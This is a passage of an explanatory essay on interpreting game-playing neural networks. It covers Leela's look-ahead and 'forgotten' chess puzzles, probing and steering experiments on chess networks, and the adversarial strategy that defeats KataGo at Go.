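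One attention head in layer 12 appeared to carry this information back to the first move. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and one of them controls how much information the first move's destination receives from the third's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

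The probe is evidence that Leela encodes the third move in these puzzles, and the interventions are evidence that it uses this information. Neither shows that Leela compares several lines of play, and the paper does not claim this. A reader commenting on the post that introduced *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* suggested that Leela may simply recognise patterns that span several moves. The experiments do not exclude this, because a memorised pattern could also include the rook's destination. The effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, so the mechanism may be partly specialised for sacrifices.

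The experimenters left out puzzles that Leela got wrong, because they saw no reason to expect the right line inside the network when the output was wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at those puzzles and often found the right line inside the network.

### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues mainly use the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It feeds the activations of a middle layer into the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. To read layer k of Leela, they run the network normally up to layer k, set the output of every later attention and feed-forward sublayer to zero, keep the rescaling steps between them, and pass the result to the policy head. This gives a complete set of move probabilities for each layer.

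The readings make sense as chess. Early layers like captures, and later ones find checks and quieter preparatory moves. In a tournament between the layers, with each playing its top move, layer 5 reached 993 Elo, layer 10 reached 1,082, layer 13 reached 1,670 and the full network 2,268. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 14 is the last.)

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by first capturing on f1 with the queen. The full network instead outputs the queen's retreat to c8, which loses.

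| Reading | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* when its solution is the top move at some middle layer but not in the output. They applied filters similar to the look-ahead study's and also required the full network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, about one for every three that the network solved under the same filters. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3%.

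The fall from 88% to 6% is an extreme case. Across the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the solution is 26% at layer 13 and 16% in the output. A small change in probability can change which move ranks first, so an experimenter should report the probabilities as well as the top move.

Much of the loss happens at the end of the network. The solution is the top move in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles at layer 13 and in 63.4% after the attention sublayer of layer 14. Only the final feed-forward sublayer follows, and by definition, the solution to a forgotten puzzle is not the top move after that. Reading the network before this sublayer is equivalent to ablating it, so the ablation restores the right move in the same 63.4% of puzzles. In the other 36.6%, the solution was already no longer the top move.

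### Whether the look-ahead still worked

In the example, layer 0 already ranks the winning capture first, and its next three moves are also captures. The network is very unlikely to have calculated a mate in two by then. Since 77.9% of the solutions to forgotten puzzles are captures, a layer that just ranks captures highly will sometimes put the right move first by luck. A correct move read from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the network has calculated anything.

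To address this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. They counted look-ahead as present if patching that square reduced the log odds of the solution more than 95% of random-square patches did, and 85.9% of the puzzles they could test passed. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

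Zeroing the single attention weight in layer 12 also had a similar effect to before. In the example, it reduced the output's probability for the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the original 5.8% came largely from information about the third move. The experimenters measured this at the normal output, so the result does not depend on the logit lens.

It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the correct readings. The experimenters took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the solution ranked first at layer 13. Zeroing the weight displaced the solution in 29.9% of these, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights. Also cutting a second head, which partly backs up the first, raised the share to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a matched control. These figures are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. But the claim that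 Leela finds the answer by looking ahead has direct support in only a minority of cases, whereas the evidence that it encodes the third move covers most of the puzzles.

### Was the output wrong by the network's own standard?

The Hex agent filled dead cells partly because its training did not penalise wasted moves. Training could also explain the forgotten puzzles. Leela's policy head learns to match the moves that a search examines most, and that search might not favour the solution.

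Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search with the settings used to generate Leela's training data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the solution, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy head towards the right move. The network was most likely never trained on them, and it seems to have applied a pattern that works better in other positions.

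The last layer often changes the network's move, usually for the better, and the forgotten puzzles are selected from the cases where the change made the move worse. On the puzzles that the full network solves, layer 13 alone ranks the right move first only 76.7% of the time. That comparison favours the last layer because it includes only puzzles that the full network got right, but the full network is also almost 600 Elo stronger than layer 13, and that gap doesn't have the same bias.

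### Why the two heads need separate conclusions

The policy head gives the forced mate in the example only 5.8%, so someone who tested that head alone might conclude that Leela does not recognise the mating pattern. Testing the value head instead would not help. With Black to move, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing, a score of −0.946 on the scale from −1 to +1. An edit that removed the mate and changed nothing else would turn the position from won to lost for Black, so Δ* would be −2 from Black's side. But the value head's score can fall by at most 0.054 before it reaches −1. Fluri and colleagues found that harmless changes often move Leela's raw score by that much, so the edit would look like a null result.

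The value head puts Black's chance of winning at 99.8% after the queen captures on f1 and at 0.3% after the queen retreats to c8. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the player's chance of winning higher after the solution than after the move the network chose.

The two heads score different positions, so the 97.0% does not measure disagreement about a single position. The value head's average estimate of the player's chance of winning is 21.6% before the solution's first move and 75.6% after it. By then, part of the puzzle has already been solved. The filters also make a high figure more likely, because they kept only puzzles where the network finds the rest of the winning line after the first move.

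The low score before the move fits the policy head's mistake. If a player chooses moves with the network's own probabilities, the chance of winning should be roughly

P(win at x) ≈ Σₘ p(m) · P(win after m),

where m runs over the legal moves. For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side averages 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the solution, even though the policy head gives it only about 17% of the probability. The value head scores the position roughly as it should for a player who will probably miss the win.

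A conclusion about these puzzles therefore has to specify both the head and the position. The policy head does not choose the winning move, and the value head does not rate the starting position as winning, though it usually does rate the position after the first move that way. Search uses this later evaluation to find the solution. With the standard settings, the program plays the solution in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after searching 8 nodes and in 97.8% after 800, so a test of the complete program would reveal almost no errors.

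### Steering against caution

To find out why the last layers reject these solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of move each layer prefers. They took concepts from the hand-built evaluation of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats, and calculated

Δc = Σₘ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)],

which is the average change in concept c if one picks moves with that layer's probabilities. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

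This is only a correlation, so the experimenters also intervened with *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the network runs. For a given layer, they calculated the direction in the activations that would most increase the final policy's preference for a concept, averaged it over many positions, and added or subtracted the result on all 64 squares. The best setting steered layer 13 and reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the policy.

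The experimenters chose that setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and no longer solved 129 others. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that appeared in both sets.

The 71.7% is less impressive than it sounds because the unsteered network solves none of the forgotten puzzles, so no intervention could lower its score. The general set is a fairer test because steering can also lower the score there. Fifty random directions of the same size did substantially worse on this set, so the result is unlikely to come from merely disturbing the network.

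A more serious objection is that steering may have made the network favor attacking moves in general, instead of correcting a bias toward cautious ones. A network that favors sacrifices more will solve more puzzles whose answer is a sacrifice, whatever caused its earlier failures. Some of the results support this objection. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, and the published percentages imply that these make up roughly 240 of the 519 gains. In those puzzles, the last layers had no correct top move to override. The solution could still have ranked second or third, so the objection isn't conclusive either.

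In reply, Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the safety concepts only represent captures, checks and sacrifices. They found that three of the four improved the solve rate more than their link with such moves would predict. They also steered at layer 2 and followed the effect through the network. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the middle layers' readings hardly changed, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the last layer. So early steering worked mainly by changing what the last layer did to the solution.

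That result makes the last layer's role much clearer, but it does not show why the layer acts as it does. If steering adds a signal in favour of attack, the last layer might respond by promoting sacrifices. A better test would remove only the part of the last feed-forward sublayer's output that lies along the safety direction, without adding anything. It would compare the effect with that of removing an equally large part in other directions, on both solved and forgotten puzzles.

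Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar diagnosis by another method. They broke the computation of a newer Leela network into many small features and studied one position closely. White has a checkmate in one move, but the network gives it 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute this preference to features that put too much weight on defence around White's pawn on g2. This independently supports the idea that an emphasis on defence can suppress a winning move, although the evidence comes from a single position.

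### Objections to the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at some layer but then output a wrong one. Because each layer is another chance for the right move to rank first, some puzzles would qualify even if the readings varied at random among plausible moves. However, the filters did not select for look-ahead, so the selection did not produce the look-ahead effects in these puzzles. Forgotten solutions also appear in the general set and in other Leela networks of different sizes, so they are not an artefact of one dataset or one network. These findings do not show in how many of the 8,648 puzzles the early right move was a lucky guess.

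The logit lens may also create answers that the network never uses. The policy head was trained on the output of the last layer, and the network never applies it to layer 9 in normal play. A small translator could be trained for each layer instead, but the usual training makes the translator match the final output, which penalises the disagreements that define a forgotten puzzle. The version of the lens used here adds no trained parts. Treating some constant terms in the rescaling steps differently changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly the same.

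The steady rise in playing strength shows that the readings contain information about good moves, but not that layer 12 selected the capture on f1 and a later layer overrode it. The experiments that intervene in the network and measure its normal output are more reliable evidence, because they show that information about the winning line still affected the move probabilities when the network ranked the wrong move first.

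Sandmann and colleagues conclude that safety priors, meaning learned preferences for safe moves, override solutions that the network has computed. There is good evidence that the last feed-forward sublayer often demotes a correct move that earlier computation supports. A preference for safety is plausibly the main reason, but this is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how the network implements the preference, that Stockfish's concepts are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and that they ran the causal experiments on a single network.

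### Networks that play at a chosen rating

Maia-3's rating input seems ideal for finding knowledge that a network has but does not express, because the weights are the same at every rating. If Maia-3 plays a fork when its rating input is set to 2500 and misses it at 700, one might conclude that it also had knowledge of the fork at 700.

The conclusion does not follow, because the rating changes the activations. The network represents the rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play, and combines this blend with the board before the first layer. At a rating of 700, the later layers might never compute the fork, even though the network has weights that could compute it.

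*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* ablated every attention head at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 and measured how much the score of a given move changed. For knight forks that attack the king and queen, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers. One shallow head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while deeper heads became more important as the rating rose.

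These measurements concern how the network arrives at a fork, and they do not show that it has found one and output another move. The figure of 0.88 comes from 368 positions in which the fork was the network's top move at every rating, so it output the fork even at 700. The study started with 500 knight forks, and a search for unexpressed knowledge would use the other 132, where some rating led to a different move. It would need a probe that detects the fork while the rating input is 700, and then an ablation at the same rating that makes the fork the top move.

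Even a positive result would differ from a forgotten puzzle, because Maia-3's task is to predict what a person of the given rating would play, and a 700-rated player often misses forks. If the network found the fork but output another move, it could be doing what it was trained to do.

### The evidence needed before writing "overridden"

For the bishop pair, suppose that an edit should lower the score by 0.10 and the evaluator's score hardly moves. An experimenter who wants to call the concept overridden would need to establish the following:

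- **The output should have changed.** A deep search confirms the 0.10 in these positions, and the network's training would have rewarded the change.
- **The network encodes the concept in these same positions.** A probe that works only where the evaluator responds correctly says little about the cases where it doesn't.
- **The concept still affects this output.** Removing the activity that encodes the bishop pair changes the score, even if only slightly, and by more than removing the same amount of other activity. If a complete override leaves no measurable effect, the experimenter has to find the effect at an intermediate stage instead.
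- **A particular later component counteracts it.** Ablating that component makes the score respond to the edit, and ablating others of similar size does not.
- **The repair is specific.** The same ablation does not produce an equally large response to control edits, or in a network that never encoded the concept.

With only the second of these, the right word is "encoded". The first three together support saying that the evaluator uses the bishop pair but gives it too little weight, possibly because nothing ever gave it more. "Overridden" also requires the last two, and a sentence that uses the word should specify which head's output the experimenter measured.

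## What probes add, and where their results were overstated

In the bishop-pair example, the probability that the concept was absent was 68% after two null results. That figure includes the case in which the network encodes the pair but does not use it. A probe can help distinguish that case from true absence.

Suppose the experimenter splits the 68% into 48% that the network does not encode the concept and 20% that it encodes it but does not use it. They train a probe on ordinary positions, then apply it to the positions that gave the null results. Suppose also that the probe succeeds 85% of the time if the network encodes the concept and 10% of the time if it does not.

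| Explanation | Before the probe | If the probe succeeds | If the probe fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 48% | 10% | 85% |
| Encoded but not used | 20% | 35% | 6% |
| Overridden, or masked by an unfamiliar position | 18% | 31% | 5% |
| Irrelevant, cancelled or redundant | 14% | 24% | 4% |

If the probe succeeds, the first explanation becomes unlikely, but the relative probabilities of the others hardly change. A failure seems to confirm the first explanation only because this probe rarely misses an encoded concept. If it missed half of them, the first explanation would have a 62% probability after a failure.

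### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. Every layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large weights, which makes each probe rely on a small fraction of the activations. This reduces the risk that the probe works out the concept for itself. For concepts with numerical values, they trained on 100,000 positions from human games and tested on another 30,000. The score was

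r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

They also trained probes on the raw input, and trained others to predict random numbers in place of a concept. A probe can read the number of White's bishops from the raw input, so finding it in layer 10 is not evidence that the network learned anything. The total score from Stockfish 8's hand-built evaluation is a better test. Probes predicted it very poorly early in the network's training, but after 64,000 training steps r² exceeded 0.75 by layer 10.

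Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a probe can miss information that the network encodes. Suppose one group of activations marks the square of any enemy queen the network could capture. A probe limited to a few activations might cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest.

The network's version of a concept may also differ from the formula that defines it. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish 8's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was much more favourable to White than Stockfish 8's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's activations apparently reflected the coming capture, which Stockfish 8 accounts for only through search.

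Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, found a similar mismatch between Stockfish's network and the hand-built formula for king safety. They examined positions where the two evaluations gave opposite sides a clear advantage. The formula often exaggerated the danger from a queen or rook that could attack the king immediately, and the network's evaluation was more realistic. They concluded that the network "clearly understands" king safety and evaluates it better than the formula does. The positions do suggest that the network's scores are better in such cases, but it could produce them by detecting particular threats, without computing anything that amounts to king safety in general.

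McGrath and colleagues are mostly careful about claiming that the network uses the concepts their probes detect. They write that the probes measure correlation, not causation, and that a network might encode something that accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself. They also point out that editing the position cannot always settle which it is. If a queen is pinned to its king, moving it out of danger puts the king in check, so the edit changes two concepts at once.

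In one place their wording goes further. They predicted AlphaZero's value output from a handful of Stockfish 8's concepts with the formula

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b),

and wrote that material "begins to be used" at 16,000 training steps, with king safety, threats and mobility following from 32,000. The weights w show which concepts the scores vary with, but the network could be computing those scores from something correlated with the concepts. A small weight is just as ambiguous. Imbalance, the part of Stockfish's hand-built evaluation that rewards the bishop pair, received a slightly negative weight. This doesn't mean that AlphaZero ignores the pair, because the formula covers other combinations of pieces too, and material and mobility may account for some of the pair's value.

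### What the shuffled Hex boards control for

Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each Hex pattern instead of collecting them from games. For boards with the pattern, they placed it somewhere on an empty board and added enemy stones at random. For boards without it, they used the same number of stones but scattered those that had formed the pattern, so a probe could not succeed by counting stones.

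The shuffled boards guard against other shortcuts, and they changed the conclusion for the two ladder patterns. Probes detected these patterns easily, but they did almost as well on the shuffled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders run along the edges, which leaves fewer possible arrangements for a probe to learn.

Shuffling suits this agent well because its first layer multiplies the whole board by a table of weights and has no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. With random weights, a probe should read original and shuffled boards equally well on average, so a consistent difference has to come from training. AlphaZero's chess network combines neighbouring squares from the start, so shuffling could make its boards harder to read even before training. Using this control on that network would therefore require repeating it with random weights.

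Lovering and colleagues conclude that the agent learned both to represent the patterns and to use them. The probes support the first part and the forced tests support the second, but nothing in the study connects the two. They acknowledge they did not show that failing to recognise a pattern on a board leads to a mistake on that board. During training, results on the forced tests began to improve before probe accuracy did, which they attribute to search finding the patterns first.

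### Stockfish without the bishop pair

Elazar and colleagues use the term *amnesic probing* for an ablation that removes the information linear probes can use to predict a concept. According to Pálsson and Björnsson's summary in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), later layers could still recover some of the removed information, probably because part of it was nonlinear.

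Pálsson and Björnsson instead trained a new Stockfish network for each of six concepts, after discarding every training position where the concept was true. This removed less than 14% of the data in each case. Each new network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data, 3,000 at each of three search depths.

| Positions missing from training | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
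|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept is a control, because it should not matter in chess. Removing it had no measurable effect, so the larger losses are unlikely to come simply from having less data.

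The new networks also valued the pieces differently. The one trained without bishop-pair positions undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without queen-advantage positions valued a queen at about half a pawn less. The one trained without knight-pair positions overvalued the second knight. A loss in Elo therefore shows that training on those positions helped, but it doesn't show that the concept is an advantage for the side that has it.

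Probes on the regular network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with nearly equal accuracy, although removing the bishop pair lowered Elo twice as much as removing the knight pair. Probe accuracy alone would not have shown which concept mattered more.

Probe accuracy on the retrained networks fell noticeably for the queen advantage and the bishop pair but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. A probe could therefore detect a concept in a network that had never trained on a position showing it. The network presumably encodes piece counts and locations for other purposes, and the probe can compute the concept from those. So even a highly accurate probe may be detecting something the network never learned as a concept.

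The Elo losses are an imperfect measure of importance too. A concept that decides games but rarely arises will have a small effect on Elo. The discarded positions are also unfamiliar to each retrained network, so some of its mistakes in them may have little to do with the concept. The error margins reflect chance in the games, not differences between training runs. The study describes only one retrained network per concept, and another run could change an Elo loss by several points. Pálsson and Björnsson add that discarding positions may have removed other useful concepts that tend to occur in them.

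### How much six concepts can establish

Pálsson and Björnsson compared the Elo losses with the results of linear, decision-tree and small neural-network probes. The table gives the correlation between Elo loss and three measures taken from each probe.

| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Fall in accuracy after retraining | Accuracy above an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
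| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

With only six concepts, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the middle column reaches that threshold. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.28 to 0.96 for the linear probe's 0.69 and from 0.43 to 0.99 for the 0.92. The data therefore don't establish that the fall in accuracy is the better measure, although it did better with all three probes.

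The results were similar when Pálsson and Björnsson predicted each concept's Elo loss from a line fitted to the other five. Using the linear probe's accuracy, the average error was 9.6 Elo, little better than the 10.2 from guessing the average loss of the other five concepts. Using the neural probe's fall in accuracy, the error was 3.7.

However, the result has limited practical value. Calculating the fall in probe accuracy requires a retrained network, and anyone who has that network can measure its Elo loss by playing games. The two measures are also not independent, because anything that damaged the network during retraining could affect both.

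Pálsson and Björnsson also tested linear probes on a network whose contents they could check, an *autoencoder*, which learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. It compressed a chessboard from 768 numbers to 32 and restored it with 99.7% accuracy. Any information in the reconstruction must have passed through those 32 numbers. But as training continued, a linear probe became worse at finding White's queen in them, while its accuracy on the reconstruction rose or stayed at 100%. The neural probe followed the information more reliably. A fall in linear accuracy can therefore mean that the network has changed how it encodes a concept rather than lost it.

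### Reading a drop on Chess960 as memorisation

Lomasov and colleagues found that their probes were less accurate on Chess960 positions, and concluded that the network relies on "memorized patterns rather than abstract understanding". One of their six concepts was the knight outpost, a square deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to drive away. The table gives the accuracy of their three probes for this concept.

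| Probe | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 83.60% | 72.36% | 72.49% |
| Logistic regression | 79.60% | 67.92% | 58.86% |
| Neural network | 62.33% | 53.12% | 56.02% |

The concept vector is a list of weights that should give positions with the concept a higher total than positions without it. Its accuracy fell by 11.2 points on Chess960, and training a new vector on Chess960 recovered only 0.1 points.

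The Chess960 probe's low accuracy on outposts could mean that the network encodes them less clearly in Chess960. If the network encoded them just as clearly but in a different form, a well-trained Chess960 probe should have done much better. A shortage of training data could also explain the result. Each probe trained on four fifths of the 40 Chess960 positions for its concept, so the concept vector's 1,024 weights were fitted using only 32 examples of an outpost.

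The 11.2-point fall is also uncertain because the test set is small. The amount of uncertainty depends on the positions without the concept, and Lomasov and colleagues do not say how they chose those positions. The next table gives the sampling error of the 72.36% figure under three possible arrangements.

| Test set | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pairs, each with one outpost position and one other | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points |
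| 40 outpost positions and 40 others | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 40 outpost positions and the 200 for other concepts, with equal weight for each group | 3.9 points | ±7.6 points |

The fall is smaller than the first margin and larger than the other two. The 83.60% also has a sampling error, which weakens the comparison further. So the 40 positions are too few to show how large the fall is for outposts, and under the first arrangement they don't establish that there was a fall.

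The results are stronger taken together, because accuracy dropped in all 18 combinations of probe and concept. The probes share positions, so these are not 18 independent tests, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. The paper's summary reports a drop of 10–20% across all methods, but only four of the 18 drops reach 10 percentage points. Even as a share of the original accuracy, only ten reach 10%, and the largest is 15%.

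Even a real fall in accuracy does not establish memorisation. Experts chose the standard and Chess960 positions separately, and the Chess960 examples may be less clear. A position labelled as an example of open files may also contain a knight outpost, so a probe that correctly detects the outpost could be marked wrong. Lomasov and colleagues themselves suggest that Chess960 positions may be harder for the network to interpret.

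The network's own move could also affect the results. The network's input included the move it had chosen, and two of the three probes used only the activations for scoring that move. Two of the concepts are advances of particular pawns, so the move alone might often reveal the answer. If the network chooses worse moves in Chess960, as its lower playing strength suggests, that clue becomes less reliable and probe accuracy falls. The study has no baseline that uses only the move.

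*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tested a similar network on 959 Chess960 starting positions. The network chose a legal move in 96.5% of them and one of Stockfish's five best moves in 66.4%. These positions have about 20 legal moves, so a random legal move would be among the best five about a quarter of the time. A network that could only repeat memorised positions would not do this well. The result makes the memorisation claim less plausible but doesn't refute it, because good first moves are not evidence about knight outposts and this was a different network.

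Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from up to 85% in early layers to 50–65% in layer 15, and they describe the later layers as thinking "like aliens". The autoencoder is a reason for caution here. McGrath and colleagues saw similar falls for threats and material imbalance in AlphaZero, and suggested that the network either discards these concepts after using them or encodes them less linearly.

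### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A probe's accuracy can fall because the network encodes less or because the new data make the concept harder to predict. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each result with two reference points. The *floor* is the best accuracy possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the *ceiling* is the best accuracy possible from the full input. The difference between them is the *headroom*. If T is the quantity to predict and O is the simple information, the floor is

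F = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

which is the share of T's variation that O can explain. The ceiling C has the same formula with the full input in place of O. The share of the headroom that the probe recovers is

U = (R² − F) / (C − F).

Garg tested this on transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate and a variance σᵢ², which measures its random error. The true effect also varies between studies, with variance τ², which the network has to infer from the spread of the estimates. The best combination weights each estimate by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the probe was trained to predict the logarithm of the total weight. The floor used only the reported variances, and the ceiling also used the estimates.

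Garg then changed the data so that more of the differences between estimates came from random error.

| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The two shares are (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82. The raw score fell by more than a third, but the probe recovered a slightly larger share of what was available. The new estimates contained less information about τ², so even a perfect method could not have kept the old score.

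The network's answers got worse even though its activations kept their share of the available information. Its error had been within 3% of that of an ideal method that knows τ², but on the changed data it was more than twice as large. A steady U therefore does not mean that the network performs well on unfamiliar data. Garg also states that the measure does not test whether the network uses what the probe finds.

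Headroom can disappear because the simple inputs are enough to predict the answer, which raises the floor, or because even the full input is not enough, which lowers the ceiling. Garg's reanalysis of the Othello network shows a high floor. A baseline that used who had placed each disc but did not track flips predicted the colour of squares with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe for black, white or empty reached only 74%. A probe that instead classified discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%, compared with a floor of 81%. Only the second probe's score is therefore evidence that the network tracks the flips.

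Lomasov and colleagues report neither the floor nor the ceiling for Chess960. As an invented example, suppose that the floor for knight outposts is 60% in standard chess and 55% in Chess960, and that unclear labels limit the best possible accuracy to 95% and 81%. The concept vector would then recover 67% of the headroom in both games, and its 11-point fall would come from the different floors and ceilings rather than from the network. If the floor and ceiling were the same in both games, the fall would mean that less information about outposts can be read from the activations in Chess960. Only measurements can show which case is closer to the truth, and underestimating the ceiling would make U look too high.

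### How to test the Chess960 claim

A better test would replace the experts' labels with a function of the board. For example, White has an outpost if a White knight stands on the fourth, fifth or sixth rank, a White pawn protects it, and no Black pawn can ever attack it. A program can apply this rule to any number of positions from both games, and because the board determines the label, the highest possible accuracy is 100%. The experimenter needs about 1,100 test positions from each game to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%.

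Each position with an outpost should be paired with a similar position without one. If White's knight has an outpost on d5, moving a Black pawn from b7 to an empty c7 may remove the outpost, because the pawn could later advance to c6 and attack the knight. The material stays the same, so the probe cannot rely on it. The two sets of positions should also match in the number of pieces and the stage of the game. Baselines should include a probe on the raw input, a network with random weights, and a predictor that sees only the chosen move.

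The experimenter would then train one probe on standard chess and another on Chess960, using the same number of positions for each, and test both probes on both games. If the Chess960 probe does well on Chess960 and the standard probe does not, the network encodes outposts in a different form in Chess960. If both probes do badly on Chess960, and so does a more flexible one, the network probably encodes outposts less clearly there.

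If the network relies on memorised positions, accuracy in Chess960 should be low in the opening and approach the standard level later, because the games start from unfamiliar arrangements but come to resemble ordinary ones as players develop and exchange pieces. In standard chess, accuracy should also be lower after rare openings than after common ones. If accuracy is equally low at every stage of Chess960, differences between the two sets of positions become a more likely explanation.

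Even this would test only what the network encodes. To find out whether the network applies the concept in Chess960, the experimenter would also have to compare how much its evaluation changes within each pair with how much a deep search's evaluation changes. Removing the activity that the probe reads should then make the network respond less to the outpost edit, but not to a control edit that moves another Black pawn without affecting the outpost.

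## A worked case: Go networks and encircling groups

Rare positions also cause the best-known failure of Go programs. Some people concluded from this failure that the programs had never properly learned what a group or a liberty is. Researchers have since edited the positions, compared activations, retrained the networks and built a network of a different type, so we can check that conclusion against several kinds of evidence.

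In Go, stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines, not diagonally, form a *group*. The empty points adjacent to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. An *eye* is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

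Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. It won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

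The adversary is otherwise a poor player that ranked at about novice level on a public server and lost to a novice on the research team. To beat KataGo, it places a small group in KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround that group until KataGo's own stones join into a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the ring's liberties. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often reflects the danger only one move before the capture. A human in KataGo's position could capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured.

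Search usually makes up for an evaluator's mistakes, but here it often fails to. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, returned to the last position in each that it could still have won, and gave it a billion simulations. It chose a losing move in all five, probably because the network misjudges the ring in nearly every line the search examines until the line gets close to the capture.

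Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another strong program, ELF OpenGo. These figures understate how widely the programs share the error, because the adversary also has to steer its opponent into building a ring, and it had learned to do that against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, beat Leela Zero with the same method by hand. David Wu, who created KataGo, set up ring positions directly in Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them.

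### What people concluded

Wu described those tests in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post that explains the attack. The post's author had been certain that such programs would learn liberties and live groups robustly, but decided that KataGo had instead learned "something pretty similar". A commenter went further, writing that the concept of liberties was "apparently not properly converged to by at least one system". Tseng, McLean and colleagues wrote in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn".

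These are three different claims. The post allows that KataGo has an approximate concept, the commenter denies that it has the correct one, and Tseng and colleagues make a claim about how the network represents rings internally. None of them says that KataGo has no concept of a liberty, although readers could easily infer that from the last two.

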